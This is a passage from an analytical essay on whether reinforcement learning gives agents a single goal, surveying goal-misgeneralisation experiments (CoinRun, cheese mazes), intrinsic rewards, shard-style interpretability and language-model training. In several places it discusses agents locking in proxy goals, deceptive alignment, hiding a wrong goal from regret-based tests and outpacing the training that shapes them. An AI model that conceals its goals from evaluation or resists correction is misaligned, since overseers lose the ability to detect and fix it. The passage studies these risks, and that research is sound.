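An agent that overrates an option will keep trying it and discover the mistake, but one that underrates an option may never try it enough to find out. The commenter's example is a network that comes to a fork. It once got a low reward by chance on the left path, so it now predicts a low reward there and goes right. If it goes left by accident, it soon turns back, because it rates turning back above going on. Suppose it picks the option it rates lower one time in twenty, and must do so five times in a row to reach a large reward on the left. It will get there about once in every three million visits to the fork.

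In another of the commenter's examples, developers take a program that already plays chess well and start rewarding it for sending its king out unprotected towards enemy pawns. The program has learned to keep its king safe, so it never makes the move, gets no reward and doesn't change. Ruthenis accepted that this could happen, but noted that a program that receives no reward doesn't get better at anything else either. The commenter had meant the example only as evidence that an agent's own habits can affect its training more than the reward does, not as a route to AGI.

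In a third example, a chess program plays against schoolchildren. In "expert" mode it earns a reward only for winning. In "novice" mode it also earns a little on each turn for keeping the two sides' pieces balanced, which is meant to make the game fairer for beginners. Early in training, the program learns to keep the balance for a long time by looking a few moves ahead and avoiding any position where either player could give checkmate. This earns so much in novice mode that the program never learns to play well in expert mode. The reward is part of the problem because it encourages stalling, just as the reward in CoastRunners encourages circling. But the program's early success also means that it sees very few positions from which it could learn to win.

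The commenter saw the same feedback loop in more sophisticated agents. One imagined agent browses the web and has read in a trusted source that conspiracy theories are dangerous to read. It leaves any page about them without storing anything, and may avoid sites that link to such pages. It stays ignorant of conspiracy theories while its knowledge of other subjects becomes superhuman. The commenter considered deceptive alignment the extreme case of this loop.

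These examples show how a tendency that training doesn't reward can survive, but not that it can improve. Ruthenis argued that the agent's abilities would stop growing wherever its concerns diverged from the reward. The web-browsing agent partly answers this, since it becomes more capable in general while its avoidance stays in place, and its growing foresight could make it better at avoiding things. In an example that comes closer to improvement, the commenter imagined a language model that adds notes from a database to its training data, then saves its own output in the same database. If it happens to develop a slight habit of retrieving one particular joke, the database fills up with copies and the model retrieves the joke more often, though not more skilfully. Ruthenis thought that this might count as a counterexample, but only because the unusual set-up lets the model partly rewrite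 its own training.

The speed-loving boat could improve its record just by choosing its courses. Suppose it wins 90% of races on straight courses and 30% on winding ones. It wins 60% of the time if it races on both equally often, but 84% if it picks a straight course nine times out of ten. Designers can prevent this particular behavior, which resembles mode collapse, by assigning the courses themselves. They have less control over what the agent does within a race, and still less in the open-ended worlds that the commenter thought AGI would need.

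### Creatures that inherit their standards

Evolution can only favour animals that leave more descendants; it can't reward an animal each time it learns something useful. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated creatures in an artificial world and gave them a way to judge events for themselves.

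Each creature has two small networks. The action network turns what the creature senses into a move, while the evaluation network turns the same information into a single number for how good the situation is. Creatures inherit both. The action network changes as the creature learns, but the evaluation network stays fixed for life. The learning signal is simply:

evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

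If a step towards a plant raises the number, the creature becomes more likely to take such steps, whether or not plants are good for it. Evolution affects this learning only indirectly, because creatures with a harmful sense of what is good tend to die before they reproduce. Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved did better than populations that did only one. When they ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, it eventually died out.

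The original experiment left out many details, including the learning rates and any statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt it as open-source software. Their world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. They ran each type of creature 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, and recorded how long it took for the whole population to die. They also tried creatures that used short lists of adjustable if-then rules in place of neural networks. The average survival times, in steps, were:

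| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The combination again did best, but most of the benefit came from learning. For the neural networks, adding learning to evolution extended survival by 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning extended it by 61. Neural creatures with evolution alone did slightly worse than creatures that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Perhaps 2,000 steps gave selection too little time to work. According to Pagliuca's *Learning and evolution* (2023), researchers still disagree after more than three decades about whether learning and evolution together find better solutions than evolution alone. Pagliuca's own experiments suggest that the answer depends on conditions such as the amount of noise during learning and selection.

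These creatures are evidence against the claim that an agent needs a well-developed heuristics generator before it can improve by its own standards. A single-layer network, about the simplest kind there is, provided their standard. But the researchers also built in the rule that turns evaluations into learning, and Ruthenis was mainly discussing agents that have to acquire such machinery through training. If developers build it in, as they do with TD learning, Ruthenis's argument is much weaker.

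Ruthenis could reply that evolution still decides which standards last, so they will tend to correlate with survival. That is true, but the correlation has to hold only where the standards affect survival. If a creature's inherited reflexes already keep it away from carnivores, it may not matter that its evaluation network rates carnivores highly. Selection would do little to correct this mistaken rating until the world changed and the creature started to learn from it.

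### When the best reward is not the designer's goal

Satinder Singh, who later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had worked on a related question a decade earlier. Given what a designer wants, what should the designer reward? Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished between a fitness function *F*, which scores an agent's whole life, and the reward function that the agent learns from. They defined the best reward function as:

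*r*\* = the *r* that gives the highest average *F* for agents that learn from *r*

The average covers all the environments an agent might live in. A reward that copies *F* is one of the candidates, so the best reward can never do worse than copying *F*. The experiments show how much better the best reward can do.

In one experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with a box in two of its corners. A closed box contains food, and the agent must open the box and eat on the next step or the food escapes. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 on an ordinary step but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. This difference made the agent play with the empty boxes and learn the way between them, so it was ready when the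 food appeared. By the end of its life, it had eaten more than an agent with the best reward based on eating alone.

During those first 10,000 steps, the agent was improving at something that did not yet contribute to fitness. A temporary encouragement might not have been enough, because the habit of opening boxes could have died out before there was any food. Singh and colleagues explain that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which learning gradually corrects. A built-in reward for opening boxes doesn't fade like this. Animals seem to have built-in rewards of this kind, since exploration keeps its appeal without any repeated association with food. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach one.

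The second experiment produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird lives in three short corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It can't see the worm until it reaches it, and after each meal a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead, but it wrongly assumes that what it senses now is all it needs to know, so it expects to find food where it has found food before. Over 10,000 steps, the average number of worms eaten was:

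- with a reward only for eating: 1.1
- with no reward, so that the bird moved at random: 60.5
- with the best reward: 408.7

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989, where novelty meant doing something the bird hadn't recently done in that place. This kept the bird searching all the corridors for its whole life.

In this experiment, rewarding novelty was far more effective than rewarding the goal alone, even though novelty has nothing to do with worms. This counts against Ruthenis's argument that training can recognise creativity only by its usefulness for G. If training instils whatever it rewards, the most successful bird will care more about novelty than about food. The result also counts against the view that the reward an agent learns from must closely track the designer's goal.

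Ruthenis could point out that the researchers chose between reward functions by counting worms, so the goal still determined, one level up, which reward trained the bird. That is accurate, but it weakens the single-goal claim. An outer process can aim consistently at G and produce an agent that learns to pursue something else, because the agent serves G better that way.

Indirect rewards help because the agent is limited. The first agent had a short life, and the bird had a poor model of its world. Singh and colleagues quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to aim directly at having as many descendants as possible. An agent without that understanding does better to value things like eating and sex for their own sake. So as agents become more capable, indirect rewards should have less of an advantage over aiming at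 G itself, which fits Ruthenis's expectation that power and accuracy rise together. But while an agent is still acquiring most of its understanding, its training might reward it for opening boxes and exploring corridors, and it could go on liking those activities even after it understood what they were for.

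## Whether variety in training settles what an agent wants

Ruthenis expected varied training to remove most leftover likings of this kind, because each new scenario gives information about what training rewards. If the boat agent has raced only on straight courses, it may want to win, to go as fast as possible or to burn as much fuel as possible, since each goal would make it race at full throttle. A course with a hairpin bend rules out speed as the goal, because the fastest boat crashes, and a long race with a small tank rules out burning fuel. After enough scenarios, only winning and goals very close to it would remain.

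Ruthenis applied this to a real agent, a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes. In a narrow set of mazes, the mouse may come to seek something correlated with cheese, such as a certain corner. If the mazes were too varied for memorised rules to work, Ruthenis expected training to produce a heuristics generator that aimed at the cheese itself. Such a mouse would work out what the cheese was and head for it, even in a non-Euclidean maze with alien cheese.

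The commenter doubted that information about the reward has to end up in the agent's goals. The agent might store it as knowledge about the world and keep its earlier goals. It could even know the exact code of the reward function without caring about it. And if it took a trillion episodes to rule out the last wrong goals, a clever agent might settle on a proxy in the first million and then learn to protect it. Constantly changing scenarios might also push the weights back and forth so much that no lasting goal forms.

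Designers don't fully control the variety, either. The commenter imagined a chatbot that helps people with tasks online and learns from their ratings. It prefers to search with Google, which gives worse results for Chinese-language users. Training therefore comes to favour English text, and the chatbot learns to steer conversations into English, leaving fewer conversations that might have corrected it.

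### When different goals produce the same behaviour

In the game CoinRun, where the only reward is for a coin that is normally at the far right, two agents with different goals would act like this:

| Level | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, coin at the right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Lava pit, coin at the right | Jumps the pit, runs right | Jumps the pit, runs right |
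| Monsters, coin at the right | Dodges them, runs right | Dodges them, runs right |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Climbs to the coin | Runs past the coin |

Both agents do the same things and get the same reward on the first three levels, so training doesn't favour either, and adding a hundred thousand similar levels wouldn't change that. The outer optimiser has something to correct only on a level like the last one.

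We can measure in bits how much a set of scenarios narrows down an agent's possible goals. Picking one goal out of a hundred equally likely ones takes about 6.6 bits. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that if the hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, an observer can learn at most one bit. Seven scenarios would be enough if each one split the remaining candidates roughly in half, but even a million would rule out none if all the candidates called for the same actions in them. So Ruthenis's claim that each added scenario rules out some proxies holds only for scenarios in which a proxy and the rewarded goal call for different actions.

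*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts this formally. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. If the goals diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, then it might produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The proof is short, because an agent with the wrong goal also does as well as possible in training.

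The result shows what can happen but doesn't show how often. A training method may have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well, and that bias may happen to favour the intended goal. Evidence of such a bias would be the kind of extra evidence that the commenter had said Ruthenis's argument needed.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. It may learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. If every verdict in training is right, these two goals are indistinguishable until someone shows the system a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch. Adding such bugs to the training would separate the goals, but it would reward predicting the engineer's verdict, because the engineer would mark the correct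 answer as a mistake. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes of a learnable kind during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training will imitate the evaluator.

Adding scenarios to training can only bring the agent closer to whatever R rewards in them, so where R is wrong, the added scenarios lead the agent away from G.

### The coin and the cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, far more than an agent needs to play new levels well. The coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

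When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and further randomisation helped more. This supports Ruthenis, because scenarios that separated the coin from its usual place did move the agent towards the rewarded goal. It also shows that varying the obstacles had done little to move the agent towards that goal. The obstacles differed across all 100,000 levels, and this variety taught the agent to get past them.

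The mouse behaved similarly. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using larger and larger regions. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large, long after the exact corner had stopped being a reliable guide.

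In another of their tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, so the preference must have come from its network or learning method. In a further test, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

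The result hardest to reconcile with the single-goal claim concerns the two parts of the CoinRun agent. One part chose its actions, and the other, a value function, estimated the reward still to come. The value function rated positions next to the end wall most highly, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times, although following its value function would have kept it by the wall. Training had given the two parts different proxies for the coin.

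These experiments are several years old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin to explain goal misgeneralisation. Later work replicated the result and examined when it occurs. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later found coins placed anywhere. The learning method also matters. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a different algorithm learned to go for the coin after further experience of levels where the coin had been moved, although it received no reward information there.

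In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how rare the separating levels can be, meaning those where the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behavior. If a mouse always goes to the corner, it scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the mouse still averages 0.99. Real training stops short of perfection, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well leave this mouse unchanged. In general, the wrong goal can survive whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

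In the experiments, the share of separating levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the share needed to prevent misgeneralisation depended on the task. It was about 10% in a version of the corner maze and a version of the keys task, and about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

They also tried choosing levels by regret:

regret = best possible score on a level − the agent's score on it

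The corner-seeking mouse has no regret on most levels and a regret of 1 on the rare ones, so a program that selects levels for high regret will keep presenting those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation on any mix of the available levels. Their strongest version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it required calculating the best possible score exactly. When the method instead estimated that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary random training in the keys task.

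This is the best evidence for Ruthenis's claim, because the researchers didn't need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent had. But the method depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a maze than in the world. Situations that separate the intended goal from the wrong one must be available for training, and the reward must be correct in them. Once the agent can recognise such a test and hide its goal, its regret will be zero and the method won't detect the wrong goal.

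### How earlier goals persist

Variety can also come in stages, with a different goal in each. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and others then learned a second. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

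The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the choices from the differences:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The scores predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. The agents had never had to choose between such objects in training, so the reward didn't determine these preferences, but the preferences still fitted a fairly consistent ranking.

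The ranking depended on the whole of an agent's training. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second that didn't have them, and agents that had trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. A simplified version of the researchers' model, with made-up numbers, suggests why. Let an object's value be the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both equally until the goal object is worth 10, and then stops:

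| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After further training on a black cross | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The agent already liked crosses, so the second stage taught it to value black only a little. No red objects appeared in that stage, so its liking for red didn't change. The agent now prefers a red ring to a black one, although its latest training rewarded black. Ruthenis's scarcity argument doesn't apply here, because liking red never reduced the agent's reward.

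Shape mattered more than colour to most of these agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. We can't infer such preferences from the reward, and they evidently vary from one set-up to another. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, so the general finding that early goals persist may be more reliable than the findings about which features their agents preferred.

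The agent's consistent ranking is compatible with either a single goal or separate attractions to red, black and crosses. An agent that simply adds up those attractions will also rank its options consistently.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. Turner, the shard theorist who had argued with Ruthenis, supervised the project. The agent had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right-hand 5 × 5 squares. The researchers studied about 5,000 new mazes in which it reached a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right-hand corner.

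The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. An agent that considered only the length of the journey would not need the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, which is how a shard should behave.

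The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through it are 128 grids of activations, 11 of which showed where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced these 11 grids with those from a maze with the cheese in another place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations in the 128 grids often, but not always, drew the agent to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there.

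The researchers could also weaken the mouse's attraction to cheese, strengthen its attraction to the corner, or do both at once without one change interfering with the other. We'd expect this if the two goals rely on partly separate mechanisms. However, the interventions didn't work in every direction. For example, reversing the corner edit didn't make the mouse avoid the corner.

In this experiment, at least, the commenter's account of contextual goals fits better than a single proxy for cheese. But the network had no memory, so it couldn't have had a heuristics generator that learned within an episode, and the cheese was hardly ever away from the corner during training. Ruthenis had always accepted that agents go through a stage of having shards. The experiment shows an agent at that stage, but it doesn't show whether a more capable one would move past it.

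### A concept of winning or a collection of cues

Ruthenis describes an agent that wins at games it has never seen. Such an agent would be more capable, and Ruthenis takes its success as evidence that the agent's "goal generator" contains some general representation of winning.

The commenter thought that learned cues could also explain the success. Suppose an agent has learned in training that two colours usually mean two teams, that a finish line is worth crossing and that a rising counter is good. In a new game with teams, a track and a counter, the agent will respond to all three cues. It has no stored answer for this new combination, but it hasn't used a concept of winning either. Neither cues nor a concept of winning could reveal the right goal in a game that had nothing in common with the earlier ones. Success at an unseen game therefore indicates that the game shares something with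 the training, and the agent can use cues to exploit those shared features.

The commenter would test the agent by telling it something that separates the goal from its usual signs. Suppose the agent learns that an option in the menu will record a win in every game at once. If all its local goals are means to winning, it should choose the option and stop playing. If it has come to like outshooting the other team and crossing finish lines for their own sake, learning about the option gives it no reason to stop.

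A single test of this kind can mislead. An agent might keep playing because it doesn't believe the news. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's behaviour against both the facts and the agent's own beliefs. An agent might also choose the menu option because training has taught it to follow cues such as hints. If it keeps playing, a defender of the single-goal claim can say that its goal was always to win by playing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that behavioural tests depend on how researchers define goals and agents, while searches inside the network depend on how they interpret its internal states.

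We can still use the test to tell two goals apart if we specify them in advance, as we did with the coin on the ledge. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent has one goal or many, because we can always describe a collection of contextual goals as one complicated goal with a clause for each context. To make the single-goal claim testable, its defenders have to say which goal they mean before the agent chooses.

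### Evolution and human goals

The commenter first described the test using an animal. Animals eat, rest, mate, flee from predators and look after their young, which usually helps them pass on their genes. Suppose an animal learns that it can clone itself and so multiply its genetic fitness. If fitness were its goal in every context, this would be the most important thing it had ever learned, and it would change how it lives. If it instead cares about food, safety and its young, it will carry on as before.

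Human evolution is a version of this test. A man can father dozens of children through sperm banks with very little effort or expense, but most men who know this don't try. People pursue food, status, love and the welfare of the children they have, and many use contraception. They also keep inventing new aims. *Subjective functions* (2025) starts from this ability to invent aims and questions whether one ultimate objective, such as reproductive fitness, can account for all intelligence.

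The commenter argued that an agent with general-purpose planning could probably outpace the outer process shaping it, as human culture seems to have outpaced genetic evolution. Ruthenis replied that culture didn't do so at once, since *Homo sapiens* spent most of its history as hunter-gatherers who were still very much subject to natural selection. By analogy, gradient descent would have some time to point an AI's heuristics generator closer to the rewarded goal before the AI could escape its influence.

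The reply makes a fair point about timing, but the outcome doesn't support Ruthenis's argument. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming began around 12,000 years ago, so there were roughly ten thousand generations of intelligent hunter-gatherers. In all that time, selection didn't give people fitness as a goal. Ruthenis could answer that gradient descent is a better optimiser because it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. That may be so, but the argument would then rest on how gradient descent works, not on the human example.

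The human case counts most clearly against the claim that general intelligence must come with a single goal. Evolution selected for one criterion, reproductive fitness, and produced generally intelligent humans who don't pursue one close proxy for it in every context. But we can't infer from one species how often this would happen or what a different optimiser would do.

Human evolution also doesn't show what happens when training often separates a goal from its proxies. Our ancestors lived in deserts, forests and tundra, but in all of them food, status and children went along with genetic fitness. Nobody could clone themselves or take a contraceptive pill. In that respect their world resembled the CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right, and we can't say what people would want if situations that separated fitness from its proxies had been common.

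Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have attached their planning to one. It could attach their planning to hunger and affection, which they already had. Ruthenis's own *Value Formation* treats having a concept of an objective as a condition for aiming directly at it. Language models, by contrast, can learn from text what a reward function is before anyone uses one to train them.

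## How language-model agents get their general abilities

Language models have this head start because developers train them to predict text first. Developers then reward the models for completing tasks that a program can check, and also train them to fit a written description of how they should behave.

Each kind of training has "outer-approved values" in Ruthenis's sense, since these are whatever the training reinforces. But they may not stay the same from one task to the next, and they may not resemble anything the developers want the finished system to care about.

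### Predicting text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it works through an enormous collection of documents and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

Suppose a document reads "the boat ran out of fuel". The model's loss on the word "fuel" is 0.69 if it gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 0.22 if it gave it 0.8.

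The formula doesn't refer to what anyone approves of. Whether a document contains a proof, a recipe or a string of abuse, the model lowers its loss by predicting it well. Turner had raised a very similar case in the comments on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, suggesting that an agent might produce the goal "win this game of Go" in one context and "talk like a 4chan user" in another without representing its reward function at all. Ruthenis asked what mechanism would produce these goals, and which goals it would produce in unfamiliar situations.

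Pretraining offers a plausible mechanism. A model can better predict the next move in the record of a Go game if it knows that the player wants to win, and the next line of a forum quarrel if it knows that the writer wants to annoy somebody. A model that predicts both well has probably learned to infer a text's purpose from context. That answers the first half of Ruthenis's question much better than the second, because a low loss on existing documents doesn't determine what the model will do in a situation nobody has written about.

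Prediction has produced a surprising amount of general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of several of the company's models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training. The last column assumes natural logarithms, and converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token:

| Model | What it could do, according to OpenAI | Loss | Typical probability |
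|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Converse fluently | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Reason usefully in steps | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which level of training loss. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, so training on prediction alone had produced learning within a conversation, much as meta-reinforcement learning does with rewards.

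Much of this supports the commenter's view. A language model gets a correction at every token, much as the boat agent could learn from every picture of the water and not only from the result. The commenter also thought an agent would benefit from something like books at the start. But a model in pretraining has no leak to patch and no way to test a patch. It trains on text about leaks that people patched for their own reasons, so its abilities can't have grown through helping it achieve its own goals.

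Ruthenis can point out that the same measure determines which changes survive in every context, as steps 2 to 5 of the numbered argument require. Step 6 would then imply that the agent is mainly concerned with something close to accurate prediction. That would be a single goal, but not one developers want an assistant to have.

However, pretraining may support Ruthenis's argument in another way. A pretrained model has been trained on text about winning, passing tests and pleasing a supervisor before it receives its first reward, so it already has the concepts that the shortcut in *Value Formation* requires. Later training might therefore give it a goal much more directly than it could a boat agent.

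### Rewarding answers that a program can check

A pretrained model can continue a page of mathematics, but it often gets the answer wrong. Developers improve its accuracy with verifiable rewards. They have the model attempt a problem several times, check the answers automatically, and compare each attempt with the others.

Suppose the problem is how far a boat travels in 2.5 hours at 12 kilometres an hour. The model makes five attempts, and a program gives 1 for the answer 30 and 0 for anything else:

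| Attempt | Working | Answer | Score | Score − average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 2.5 | 30 | 1 | +0.6 |
| B | 12 × 2, forgetting the half hour | 24 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C | 12 + 2.5 | 14.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| D | 10 × 3, misreading both numbers | 30 | 1 | +0.6 |
| E | 12 × 3, rounding the time up | 36 | 0 | −0.4 |

The average score is 0.4. The update makes the tokens in attempts A and D more likely and those in the other three less likely. The same rule trained the boat agent, with the group's average as the "usual score". A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores.

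The score depends only on whether the final answer was 30. Attempt D gets as much credit as attempt A, even though D reached 30 through two mistakes that happened to cancel out. The score also doesn't reflect why the model tried to solve the problem or whether anyone benefits from the answer.

If all five attempts fail, or all five succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all five attempts about 95% of the time. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. XLand's designers had to filter their tasks for the same reason.

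The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much such rewards could achieve almost on their own. According to the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without showing it human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers, code that ran properly and reasoning set out in the required format. It learned to reason well, but the accuracy reward did not depend on readability, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese.

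DeepSeek fixed this in the full R1 model by alternating between imitation and reward:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It earned rewards on reasoning tasks for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. It generated many answers, and DeepSeek selected the best and mixed them with other material, including writing tasks. The model then imitated about 800,000 of these examples.
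4. It earned rewards on requests of every kind, now including scores from a neural network that estimated which answers people would prefer. The purpose was to make it more helpful and less harmful while improving its reasoning further.

R1-Zero is evidence against the view that general problem-solving needs a reward that stands in for human values. It was rewarded for matching an answer, which is about as poor a proxy for those values as the rat's sugar water. The full R1's reward included a general measure of what people prefer only in the last stage of training, after the model could already reason.

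Ruthenis could reply that the rewards still cluster around a natural goal, getting the right answer. The commenter could say that algebra and debugging need different local goals and share only a reward of 1 from the checker. The scores fit both descriptions. Unlike the lever-pulling networks, R1 never received the reward as an input, so it would have had to infer that the reward existed.

### Thousands of small worlds

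An agent that books flights or repairs software has to act, see what happened and act again. To train one, developers need environments, which here means software with tools, tasks and a way to check the result. Writing environments by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have language models write them.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wide range of these projects. Scale-SWE turns software projects into exercises by having one agent build a working copy, another write the tests and a third describe the problem. In CLI-Gym, agents break a computer system to produce errors for other agents to learn from. AgentScaler draws on 30,000 software interfaces, and MedAgentGym turns biomedical data into coding tasks. Working through tools can help even in mathematics, which doesn't seem to need an environment.

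*Agent World Model* (2026) describes a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks. Each environment is a small program backed by a database, and agents use all of them through a common interface. An agent trained on ten environments performed much worse than it had before training, probably because it fitted its behaviour too closely to those ten. Training on a hundred produced substantial gains, and training on 526 produced more. On three benchmarks, agents trained in these environments also did well in domains outside their training.

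The failure with ten environments refines the rich-world claim by showing that too little variety can be worse for a pretrained model than no further training. The agent already had general abilities from pretraining, but practising tool use towards clear goals in so few environments made it worse. CoinRun agents trained on too few levels memorised them, but those agents had no prior abilities to lose.

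Other groups report similar transfer. In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated difficult tasks with easily checked results, and found that training on them also helped outside the training domains. Some of their environments included simulated users, whose erratic behavior could spoil an attempt through no fault of the agent. The researchers reduced this effect by comparing attempts across a whole environment instead of on one task at a time.

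In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek isolated the effect of reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks. The tasks were hard. On a sample of 50, an experimental version of DeepSeek's own model solved 12%, and the best competing model solved 62%. The researchers then took a model that had learned only by imitation and trained it with reinforcement learning solely on synthetic tasks, with long reasoning switched off. It improved substantially on tests of whether its skills transferred to other tasks.

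These collections are the closest that language-model training has come to the commenter's "training days". The task changes constantly, and each one has its own criterion for success. As with XLand, however, a single aim fits them all, in this case "complete the task you were given". That aim is a better proxy for what developers want than stacking crates or standing near a pyramid, because doing what people ask is most of an assistant's job. A defender of the single-goal claim can therefore say that the rewards do encourage approved behaviour, even though nobody wrote "be a good assistant" into the checks.

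The commenter had also imagined a world that supplied the agent with subgoals. In these environments, a task description supplies the main goal and a program checks whether the agent has met it. The agent may come up with its own subgoals, such as looking up a customer's address before changing an order, but it never has to work out which main goal is worth pursuing.

### New abilities or old ones

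If pretraining already built the general machinery, rewards may only have taught the model to use it more reliably. That would undermine Ruthenis's claim that the heuristics generator and its goal develop together, because the generator would exist before training rewarded the goal.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is largely what happens. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@*k*. It asks whether a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

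pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Invented figures for two problems show how this can happen:

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

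Training has made the model almost three times as likely to succeed on the first try, but has also removed an approach that occasionally solved the harder problem. Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed in this way as training went on. The original models already sometimes produced the same reasoning as the trained models. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

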